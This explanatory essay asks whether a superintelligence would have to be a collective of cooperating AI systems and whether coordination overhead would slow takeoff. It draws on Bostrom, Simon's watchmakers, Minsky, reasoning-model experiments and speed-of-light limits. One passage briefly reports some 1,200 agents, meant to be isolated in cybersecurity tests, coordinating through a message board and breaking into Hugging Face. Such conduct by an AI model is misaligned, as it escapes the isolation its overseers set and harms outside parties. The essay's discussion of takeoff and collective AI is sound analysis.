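# Must a superintelligence be made of many cooperating systems, and would that slow its takeoff?

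## What does it mean for a superintelligence to be made of cooperating parts?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system more capable than large organizations of humans across almost all cognitive work. Writers have often pictured it as a single mind, but others think anything so large would have to consist of many smaller intelligences working together, as a company consists of its employees. Employees lose time waiting for answers and redoing work that a colleague misunderstood. If the parts of a superintelligence had similar delays, takeoff, which is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, might take longer than people have forecast for a single mind. The speed of takeoff determines how long governments and companies would have to notice that something is going wrong and respond.

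Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what one means by "superintelligence" and, even more, by "made of parts".

### Superintelligence and its three forms

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines two points on a continuous scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat this group, and in a tenth of the time or less. The group is limited to 2010 technology because, with better tools, it might build an ASI to do the work. AlphaGo is not an ASI because it is superhuman only at the board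 game Go.

This definition leaves open how many minds the system contains. Genewein and colleagues note that one ASI may be a collective of millions of instances (running copies of a model) acting in parallel. They set the bar high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. They also don't think the members have to be superhuman. They think millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would very plausibly amount to the step from AGI to ASI.

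In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, as people can do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, which takes its definition from Bostrom. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* describes corporations as the closest existing thing to a collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

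*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the collective form of superintelligence unfavorably with the speed form. A collective can only help with tasks that people can break into parallel pieces, it generally loses more to communication, and none of its members is as fast as the single fast mind. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide grants one exception, that a group can bring diverse knowledge and approaches, but adds that a single fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

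The same guide gives an example of the slowness that organizations are known for. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as fast as any individual, but the company as a whole may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. However, Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. A collective that deliberated slowly might still design a fast single mind, after which its slowness would no longer matter.

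### Four senses of "made of parts"

In the most literal sense, every large AI system already consists of parts, because it runs on many processors. Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* observes that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so many moderately fast chips connected together would be enough. A neural network spread over thousands of chips has parts in this sense, but it is still one program. No chip has its own task, and the chips exchange only the intermediate results of calculations.

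A single trained network can also contain specialized modules. For example, current mixture-of-experts models send each piece of input through only a few of their many subnetworks. Richard Ngo stresses in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that one training process shapes all the modules in such a network toward one objective, and they fit together rigidly but efficiently. Ngo thinks this is why a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating.

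By contrast, copies of one model that exchange messages are sub-agents, meaning parts of a larger system that each pursue a task by themselves. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes an agent that meets a hard problem, starts copies of itself, gives each a piece of the work and recombines the results. The copies begin with the same abilities but learn different things after they split, so something has to combine what they learn.

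Finally, the parts may be agents with goals of their own. Evans and colleagues imagine a labor department's AI that audits a corporation's hiring algorithm. The two systems are useful because they have different goals. Ngo's collective could also take this form, since its members might have conflicting large-scale goals.

A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, but proposed two tests to help distinguish them. The first is whether two sets of computers would both still act purposefully if every cable between them were cut. Separate copies of an AI would, but if the cut divided the processors running one network, or the network's modules, then in general neither half could do anything useful. The second test is whether the parts have different final goals, in which case one might, for instance, randomize its actions to keep another from predicting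 them. This test distinguishes a group of copies with the same goals from a market or a system of checks and balances.

Merely running many copies does not make a collective either. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence by an inequality:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ achieves alone on task $x$, $\mathcal{I}$ is the structure through which the agents interact, and $g$ is what the group achieves. The group has to achieve more than its best member does alone. Adding agents or improving each one doesn't guarantee this, since even a thousand agents remain separate if they never read each other's outputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a makeshift message board was enough to connect them. OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly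 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but the agents used the board to coordinate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) takes up the further question of whether such a group also counts as one agent, with aims that belong to the whole, by contrasting a synchronized team with a random assortment of individuals.

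The argument that cooperation would slow takeoff applies only when the parts are copies or agents with separate goals. Communication between processors and modules takes time, but that time is already included in the speed of any present-day model, and a human-level AI at the start of takeoff would have the same overhead. A machine so large that signals take long to cross it may be an exception. Copies working as sub-agents add the work of dividing a task, explaining it and reconciling the results. Separate goals add bargaining and distrust.

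Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 spontaneously produce internal debates, in which different perspectives question and correct each other, and that these debates account for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. They conclude that intelligence is social even inside one model. That may be right, but the perspectives share one network and take turns in one stream of text, so the debate involves no waiting for a separate system to respond. If anything, the finding suggests that a system can have many of the benefits of a group without being divided into sub-agents.

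### Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and the loop between them

The fastest takeoff that people seriously discuss is called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a post critical of the idea, describes it as a jump from the capability of one human to that of human civilization in days or hours. A slow takeoff would last years or decades. Chan and colleagues are concerned with something in between, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. Anyone arguing that coordination would delay takeoff therefore has to estimate how long the delay would be. If coordination added three weeks in total, it would rule out a takeoff of hours but hardly change one that took a year.

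Most accounts of a fast takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In the older version, a single "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems designs its own successors and soon leaves people behind. The AI researcher François Chollet summarized this version in order to attack it, and MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responded to him. Chan and colleagues instead describe a workforce in which AI systems enlarge the effective research staff, and the larger staff builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands of people. Part of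 the loop is already running, since Anthropic's figures, which they cite, show that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work without close human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. AI researchers remain divided over whether the loop would become explosive, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

In this newer version, a collective produces the fast takeoff, so refuting it requires showing that the system's parts get in each other's way, not just that there are many of them. Chan and colleagues list this among the frictions, noting that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to do the most valuable research in parallel. Researchers use growth models to try to estimate that loss.

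### The argument in premises

Put in order, the case for a slower takeoff runs as follows.

1. A sufficiently large intelligence must consist of sub-agents.
2. The sub-agents must coordinate.
3. Coordination takes time that grows with the size of the system, or else the sub-agents have to learn it, which also takes time.
4. Nothing cancels this delay.

Therefore takeoff is slower than it would be if an intelligence could grow without dividing.

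Premise 2 is the least controversial, given the definition of a collective above. Evans and colleagues come close to asserting premise 1 outright. They call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and warn against policies that aim to prevent a technology that may never exist. But they think the intelligence explosion is plural and has already begun, and they do not conclude that progress will be slow.

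Premise 3 contains two different claims. The first is that coordination overhead rises with size, so each enlargement improves the system less than the one before. Genewein and colleagues consider this friction plausible because larger groups need more orchestration and bureaucracy, and returns may diminish quickly, depending on how these grow for AI. Human science is an ambiguous precedent. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist, counted from four different lists, fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. PhilGoetz blamed organization, arguing that no community can absorb most of what its members produce. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, replied that the easy discoveries went first and that each experiment in that field had been far harder than the last. This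 commenter doubted that science would advance as fast today with an establishment the size of the one in the 1700s. The counts fit both explanations, and only PhilGoetz's involves coordination.

The other claim in premise 3 is that AIs would first have to learn to cooperate. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) argues that evolution strongly selected humans for the ability to model other humans, while developers will probably not select AIs for it, so close cooperation would take "some hard-to-predict amount of time" to appear. This delay would happen only once, and much of it may come before takeoff begins. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's post about takeoff, pointed out that developers will probably have used every source of improvement they can find by the time they reach human-level AI. That should include coordinated copies, if they are useful. The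 agents with the improvised message board suggest that AIs are already learning to cooperate.

Premise 4 is hard to defend because it is a claim that something does not exist. More workers, faster processors or more efficient communication might each make up for the lost time, and a defender has to rule out all of them together. The opposite assumption is also questionable. Holden Karnofsky has argued that a population of AIs with human-like skills, about as numerous as humanity, would threaten civilization even without superintelligence. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that his argument assumes the AIs could coordinate fluidly across their whole population.

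### "Must" and "would in practice"

Many people who agree that a superintelligence will have many parts hold a weaker view than premise 1. Ngo, for example, argues that whoever trains an AGI will want to make many copies of it to get more work done, and to connect the copies so that they share what they find. These incentives are a good reason to expect a collective, but no reason to think a single mind of the same ability is impossible.

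The claim that coordination has to slow takeoff needs the strong premise, that a single large mind cannot be built at all. Suppose instead that a developer could build either one large mind or a swarm, and picks the swarm because it would reach superintelligence sooner. The swarm spends some of its time on coordination, but takeoff is still faster than it would have been with the single mind. A voluntary division slows takeoff only if the developer chose it for some other reason, such as cost, or wrongly expected it to be faster. This could happen, since Genewein and colleagues leave open whether adding agents makes better or worse use of computing power than enlarging a model.

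Even the strong premise leaves "sufficiently large" undefined. If a single mind can outdo tens of thousands of experts before it has to divide, then takeoff is over by the time premise 1 applies. A defender needs a limit between one human-level mind and superintelligence. There are two candidates, one from the theory of complex systems, associated with Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, and one from physics.

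*Argument for a powerful AI being unlikely*, posted on the forum LessWrong in about 2015, relies on the strong premise. It assumes that intelligence is a social skill, the ability to take apart other people's ideas and reassemble them. The idea of the atom, for example, began as an indivisible unit, was revised when atoms turned out to have parts, and changed again with quantum physics. On this view, inventions come from the whole of humanity, a network in which each brain is a node. The author argued that one node with an IQ of 10,000 would not become very powerful or make the network very powerful, and that an AI would be a better node than any human, "but still just a node". The author thought a lone intelligence was almost a contradiction in terms.

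One commenter asked why an AI should be a single node. Two programs can already run in parallel on one computer and exchange messages, the commenter argued, so if intelligence needs communication, an AI could split into many sub-AIs that communicate. The author largely conceded the point, agreeing that a "robotic super-humankind" could outcompete people, but suggested that the hardware for so many minds would be prohibitively expensive. The commenter replied that a single graphics chip could already run a network of a billion synapses at 1,000 cycles per second, that hardware was improving quickly, and that a company like Google would willingly spend a billion dollars on a working AGI. The estimate by Chan and colleagues, of millions of researcher-equivalents on one developer's machines, suggests that the commenter was right about the hardware.

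Another participant thought an intelligence explosion was more likely to be distributed, as the economist Robin Hanson had argued in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but would not "bet the house on it". Engineers accept an occasional paper jam in a printer but still guard against fire because it does far more harm.

The reply about sub-AIs refutes the claim that powerful AI is unlikely, but not the claim that its takeoff would be delayed, because it still assumes that intelligence needs many communicating parts. It only moves those parts inside the machine, where they are no longer limited to the speed of human conversation. Going from one such AI to a great many would still take some time, though perhaps very little compared with the time it took to build the first. The support for the strong premise came entirely from the history of human thought. It is plausible that people need other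 people to think well, but this concerns minds with human limits. Showing that every large mind has to be divided into parts would require a more general argument.

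## Does complexity force a mind to be built from semi-independent parts?

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, came closest to supplying such an argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system complex if it has many parts whose interactions make the behavior of the whole hard to infer, and he observed that such systems are usually hierarchies. By a hierarchy he meant a system made of subsystems, which are themselves made of smaller subsystems, whether or not any part is in charge of the others. For example, a book is made of chapters, sections and paragraphs, and an animal is made of organs, tissues and cells.

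Simon explained the pattern by how long complex things take to form. Something that can form in stages is more likely to come into existence than something that has to form all at once.

### The two watchmakers

In Simon's example, Hora and Tempus each make watches of 1,000 pieces, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora fits the pieces together in groups of ten, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

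Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding any one piece. The chance that Tempus gets through a whole watch is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 43 in a million (Simon gives 44). The chance that Hora gets through a group of ten is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. To compare their working times, Simon multiplied three ratios:

$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}}\approx 4{,}000$$

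The first ratio compares the number of assemblies each watch requires, 111 for Hora and one for Tempus. The second compares the work lost to an interruption, about 100 pieces for Tempus and five for Hora. The third compares the number of attempts each needs per success, which is roughly 20,000 times as high for Tempus. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

The exact ratio is closer to 2,000. Placing $n$ pieces in a row without an interruption takes $(0.99^{-n}-1)/0.01$ placements on average. That is about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies. Simon counted only five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten pieces. The error hardly affects his argument, and Simon warned against taking the number seriously as an estimate for evolution.

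The interruption rate matters much more. If the phone rings once per thousand pieces, the same formula implies that Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If it never rings, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 1,110 placements instead of 1,000. The extra 110 join finished groups together, and this small amount of coordination work is well worth doing only when unfinished work is fragile.

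This makes Simon awkward to cite in support of premise 1, that a sufficiently large intelligence must consist of sub-agents. In his example, the divided watch is finished sooner. If minds are like watches, a mind made of semi-independent parts should take less time to develop than an undivided one, but the case for a slower takeoff needs it to take more. Simon also wrote only that complexity "frequently" takes a hierarchical form, not that it must, and he discussed nylon, a long chain of identical units, as a limiting case.

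Training a neural network isn't much like how Tempus works, either. Each training step slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a half-trained network still runs, though less well. If the computers fail, engineers can resume from the last saved copy.

Simon also applied his argument to problem solving, where he thought any recognizable progress could play the role of a finished group. He imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it blindly would take about fifty billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Training has something like the clicks, because the algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, although the weights, unlike the dials, affect each other. The stable stages on the way to a large mind could therefore be earlier versions of the whole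 mind.

### Nearly independent parts

Simon's other idea was that hierarchies tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions between subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. He described a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room will reach the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms will take days to even out. The rooms have almost no effect on each other over a short period, and over a long period each is affected only by the others' average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is then enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change.

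According to Simon, companies work somewhat like this too. Employees deal mostly with their own departments, and senior executives plan further ahead than their subordinates and probably interact less often. A similar structure in a large AI wouldn't necessarily slow its takeoff. The whole might change only at the pace of the exchanges between its parts, even if the parts improved quickly, but the weak connections would also let each part do most of its work without waiting for the others. An engineer who wanted faster exchanges could also strengthen the connections.

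We can't be sure how common such systems are. Simon admitted that if some complex systems are not hierarchical, people may fail to notice or understand them. Large neural networks might be an example, since people can build them without understanding most of what happens inside.

Neither of Simon's ideas depends on whether the parts have goals. He applied the watchmaker argument both to proteins and to the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up at Alexander's death into some of the large pieces that had composed it. The same arithmetic applies to amino acids, which have no goals, and to the generals who fought over those pieces, who did. Simon's argument is a good reason to expect a large mind to have parts, but not to expect those parts to be sub-agents.

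### Minsky's mindless agents

*The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, fills that gap less well than it may seem to, because the parts it describes are so small. Its *Prologue* proposes to build a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself", which Minsky called agents. The name is misleading today because an "AI agent" now means a system that can do a whole job. An agent in Minsky's sense is about the size of a subroutine in a computer program, as Singh (2003) explains in *Examining the Society of Mind*. Singh warns against picturing a human community, because people are general-purpose and each of Minsky's agents does one narrow thing.

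The agents in Minsky's theory must be mindless because he wanted to explain how intelligence can arise from things that lack it. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he rejected the "homunculus", a little person inside the head whose behavior is supposed to explain that of the whole person. If the parts of a mind were themselves minds, we would still have to explain how those minds worked. In *Falling in Love*, a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky (2005) similarly objected that the idea of a single Self provides no smaller parts from which to build a theory. This gives psychologists a good reason to look for parts, but it has little to do with how large one mind can grow.

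Minsky's agents barely communicate with each other, either. He thought them too simple to understand one another's languages. As Singh describes the theory, agents often send no messages at all, because linked representations change together. When one group of agents updates its record of an object's location, the corresponding record in another group changes at once. In other cases, an agent switches other agents on. Minsky called the usual relationship between groups of agents "exploitation", meaning that one group uses another's activity without understanding how it works. He did think signals between them take time, and that this is partly why people are never conscious of the exact present. However, the speed of human thought already includes that delay.

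A defender of premise 1 can still find some support in Minsky. In an unpublished 1976 draft quoted by Singh, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wrote of "sub-persons" and suggested that people's conversations with themselves really happen. In the finished theory, different parts of a person can have different goals, but only in the sense that a thermostat has a goal. Each goal is a stored description of some state that a mechanism acts to bring about.

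*Seeing a Mind as a Cloud of Resources*, from the same later book, is more useful to the defender. Minsky argued that each high-level way of thinking draws on hundreds of lower-level processes, so several ways of thinking running at once would interfere with each other. Some management is therefore necessary, which could be why thinking seems to proceed one step at a time. If such conflicts multiply as a mind grows, even a mind with no sub-agents has a coordination problem. But this would slow every large mind, so it doesn't show that a collective would take off more slowly than a single mind.

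### Intelligence as social at every level

Evans and colleagues take the word "society" more literally than Minsky did. They argue that human intelligence was never a property of individuals. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and in this sense the system was more intelligent than he was. Language models continue this series because they learn from the record of human communication. They expect more powerful AI to come from "composing richer social systems", in which one perspective inside a model's reasoning might start a subordinate society to work on a subproblem and then dissolve it.

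This history may not carry over to AI. Brains have changed little since the invention of writing, so people could get more intelligence than one person had only from a group or its tools. AI developers can also make the network larger. A model that learns from the writings of millions of people brings much of what a society knows into a single mind, which supports the case for a single mind at least as much as the case against it.

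The network scientist Petter Holme replied to the essay with *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He pointed out that groups can also be collectively stupid, and that the diminishing returns in academic science suggest collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might roughly cancel out at present, in which case societies of AI agents would get no further than people have. Holme conceded that this was another analogy with human society and proposed that everyone stop relying on such analogies.

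### Voices inside a single model

Evans and colleagues have more direct evidence, from experiments that two of them helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave the same 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and to ordinary chat models, including close relatives of those two. They compared the text that each model wrote while working toward an answer.

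Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four conversational behaviors: asking and then answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. After adjustment for length, the share of texts that repeatedly asked and answered questions was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 45.9 points higher for QwQ-32B than for their respective chat counterparts.

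The judge also estimated how many voices each text contained, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each voice and assigned every word to one of them. It found seven voices in a text where DeepSeek-R1 was rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including one that proposed alternatives and another that objected when they changed the meaning. To check the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86, where 1 is a perfect ranking). It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check can't show whether the judge would also find several voices in one person thinking aloud.

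To test whether the conversational style helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to pick out a feature that is active on exclamations of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

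| Change to the "surprise" feature | Accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems |
|---|---|
| Weakened (−10) | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened (+10) | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature made all four conversational behaviors more frequent. It also made the model check results and backtrack from dead ends more often, so it is hard to tell which of these changes raised accuracy. A model that writes "Oh!" or "Wait" more often may just catch more of its own mistakes. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features instead, accuracy rose only about 4 points more than when they strengthened random features of other kinds. Most of the 28-point gain seems to come from this particular feature rather than from conversation in general.

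A third set of experiments trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. It also began to question and contradict itself more often, although it was not rewarded for this, while reconciliation hardly increased. By the 120th of 250 training steps, the judge could distinguish two personas in the text, which used "we" to refer to them.

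Kim and colleagues also first trained some models on worked solutions, written either as dialogues or as monologues about the same problems. After 40 further steps, the Qwen model that started from dialogues had reached 38% and the one that started from monologues 28%. For a similar model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so dialogue sped up learning but didn't improve the final result, at least for Qwen.

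These results are good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason, at least on puzzles like these. They are much weaker evidence that the model is a group, because the voices share one network and training rewarded the final answer, which gave them no separate goals to bargain over. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether such a text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

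Defenders can point out that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained more internal dialogue on harder problems. If that trend continues, a superintelligence's problems might require very large internal societies, which could outgrow a single stream of text and need separate copies of the model. This is plausible and roughly what Evans and colleagues predict. But showing that copies are useful for hard problems would not show that a single mind couldn't solve them.

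### Single models that kept growing

Building a robot convinced Minsky that only a society of different processes could be enough for a mind. In the late 1960s he, Papert and their students built a machine that used cameras and a mechanical hand to copy children's block structures. It needed hundreds of small programs, with names like See and Grasp, and no single method worked well by itself, as Singh recounts.

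Later progress in AI mostly went the other way. For years developers got their largest gains by training single, general networks with more data and computing power, and one large model came to outperform many small specialized ones on a wide range of tasks, especially in language. If complexity forced a mind to divide into semi-independent parts at anything like the scale of these models, making them larger should have stopped improving them.

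A defender can reply that large networks are societies on the inside. They do contain specialized modules, which supports the claim that large minds have parts. But these modules have nothing to negotiate, so they don't need the kind of coordination that is supposed to delay takeoff. Even parts that different people made separately can work together without negotiating. For example, users of image generators download small packages of adjustments to a model's weights and add several of them together. The combination mostly behaves as the users would expect, even though the packages never exchange messages.

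Cost is a more serious obstacle to enlarging single models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost at least $100 million to train, and few organizations can afford to keep multiplying that figure by ten. At some point developers may get more for their money by dividing the work among many customized copies of one model, but that wouldn't show that a larger single model was impossible.

The best argument from complexity may be one that Minsky made about skills. His *Glossary and Bibliography* includes an "exception principle", according to which the more one builds on a foundation, the more disruptive it becomes to change it. A system tends to stop growing once the damage from any change outweighs the immediate gain. A tightly connected mind that tried to improve itself might reach this point, where every repair breaks something else, while a mind of semi-independent parts could replace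 them one at a time. Reaching it would be a real obstacle to recursive self-improvement. But replaceable parts don't have to be agents, any more than Hora's groups of ten did. Developers can also avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch, which takes time and a lot of computing but no cooperation between minds.

Past gains can't prove that a single network could grow to superintelligence, since the need to divide into parts may appear only at some larger size. Neither Simon's argument nor Minsky's can be used to estimate that size, whereas a limit on how fast signals can cross a machine could at least be quantified.

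## Does the speed of light limit how large a single mind can be?

Nothing can carry a message faster than light. Signals in optical fiber move at about two-thirds of light speed, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes, or about 20 centimeters per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A 1-gigahertz processor takes a step every nanosecond. If more than 20 centimeters of fiber separates two such processors, the data each receives from the other is more than one step old.

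Engineers call this delay latency. Fiber across a 100-meter hall has a latency of half a microsecond, or 500 of the processor's steps. A signal to the far side of the Earth takes about 100 milliseconds, or 100 million steps, and a faster processor would take even more steps in that time. The physical argument for premise 1 is that a mind that keeps getting larger or faster must eventually do most of its thinking in places that lack recent information about each other, at which point it is arguably many minds rather than one.

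A human brain doesn't have this problem. Signals cross it in roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds and its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so news from the far side is only a step or two old. Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technology, proposed a measure of this in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999):

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{time per step}}$$

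$S$ is the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. Sandberg estimated it at about 1 for the brain. A computer with 1-gigahertz processors would have to fit inside a shoebox to match that. But the comparison is too strict, because one processor step does much less than one human thought. Much of the disagreement about latency is about what should count as a step.

### Minds too fast to stay together

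Jacob Cannell, a software engineer, argued in about 2011 that very fast minds would drift apart. Cannell compared the time people need to communicate with the time they need to think. For most of history, a message could take months to cross a continent, more than a billion times as long as a neuron takes to fire. Groups invented words and ideas much faster than they could exchange them, so dialects grew into separate languages. A message now reaches the other side of the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, and Cannell thought cultures were converging again.

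An electronic mind organized like a brain might think a million times as fast as a person. It would experience a year every thirty seconds, and would wait what felt like a day or two for a distant website to respond. Communication would seem as slow to it as it was for people before the telegraph, and it could hold a real-time conversation only with minds in the same building. At a billion times human speed, light would travel just 30 centimeters in each second the mind experienced. (Cannell wrote 300, which is ten times too many.) The core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer. Cannell concluded that a single agent in control of the world, or even a world government, would be unlikely or impossible at such speeds.

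One reader pointed out that electronic markets already face a similar limit. Trading machines more than a few kilometers apart can't usefully exchange messages, because prices change before the messages arrive. Other readers objected that an AI could wait, or could run more slowly than its hardware allows. That seems right, because a mind that values its unity can give up some speed to keep it. Cannell's argument then limits how fast a large mind can think as a whole, not whether it can exist.

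The analogy with languages has another weakness. Two copies of an AI can periodically exchange the changes in their weights and combine them, which two villages could not do with their vocabularies. Engineers have tested whether the combined AI still works.

### Planet-sized computers

In a 1999 review, Sandberg sketched some extreme cases. One, which he called Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometers and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Each of its processing steps takes a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and its processing nodes are 0.3 millimeters across, the distance light travels in that time. A signal between two randomly chosen points on the surface would take some 40 billion steps on average.

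Zeus is also mostly wiring. Only 1% of each node's links go to distant nodes, but these links fill nearly the whole interior. The nodes form a layer 1,350 meters thick at the surface, rather like the gray matter around a brain's white matter. Another of his designs, a ball of quark matter called Chronos, is about a hundred times smaller than Zeus but has a much higher $S$, because each of its steps would take only as long as a nuclear reaction.

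Sandberg thought a mind could cope with such delays by working at several speeds. People can react quickly even though the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, because fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own and slower systems intervene when needed. People feel that they consciously started actions that in fact began before they were aware of them, and they still feel like a single mind. A larger mind might have more of these levels. Simon's building has the same structure, since temperatures even out within each room long before they do across the whole building.

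Zeus may or may not count as one mind. If somebody cut every cable between its two halves, each half might well go on acting purposefully, and by that test Zeus was already two minds. But Sandberg noted that a person with a severed corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, still feels like one person. Whether Zeus is one mind or two may not matter much for takeoff, which depends on what the system can do and how soon.

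In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg worked out how large a computer can be if a signal has to cross it within one step. Its radius must be less than $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the duration of the step, or half that if the sender needs a reply. For nanosecond steps, the limit is about 15 centimeters. But an Earth-sized computer could synchronize all its parts 25 times a second, which is faster than people make most of their decisions. The earlier paper estimated that a mind thinking at human speed could extend 30,000 kilometers before delays slowed it down.

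These limits restrict how quickly all the parts of a mind can agree, but not their total output. Sandberg observed that if only total computing capacity matters, a larger computer is always better. Much useful thinking also needs no agreement along the way. A mind looking for a proof could search different branches in different places for hours, and would only need the result from the branch that succeeded.

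Heat somewhat strengthens the case for division. At 100 watts per cubic centimeter, roughly the power density of today's processors, a sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface can have a radius of at most 29 centimeters. Pumping coolant through it or running it more slowly allows a larger radius. In one of Sandberg's examples, slowing the machine to 3% of full speed lets its radius grow from 470 meters to 470 kilometers, so the larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing. Each region that can stay synchronized becomes about 30 times as wide, but the machine becomes 1,000 times as wide, so it contains about 30,000 times as many of these regions. The best way to get more computing out of a very large machine therefore makes it less unified. This supports premise 1, but only for machines far larger than anything a superintelligence is known to need.

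### Do large brains divide because of delay?

Animal brains could test the argument, since they vary greatly in size and nerve signals are much slower than light. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo, Doty and colleagues calculated that an average fiber between the two temporal lobes of the human brain takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. This delay is tolerable for a task that needs a single crossing, but too long for one that needs signals to go back and forth several times. They conjectured that the neurons for each urgent, finely detailed task therefore gather in one hemisphere, and that this is why the hemispheres specialize. If so, elephants and whales should have very specialized hemispheres too.

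Larger brains have longer signal delays. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009) found that the expected delay between the hemispheres is twice as long in humans as in macaques, because the connections are longer but not thick enough to compensate. The fastest fibers compensate better. Among primates whose brains differ 97-fold in mass, signals cross in 3 to 9 milliseconds along these fibers and in 11 to 38 milliseconds along fibers of median thickness.

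The conjecture also predicts that larger brains rely more on connections within each hemisphere. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) reports scans of 138 people that match this prediction. Connections within hemispheres were stronger in larger brains, while connections between hemispheres were only marginally stronger. But delay may not be the cause. Ringo and colleagues also argued that long connections take up too much space, which is the problem with Zeus, and the scan results fit both explanations.

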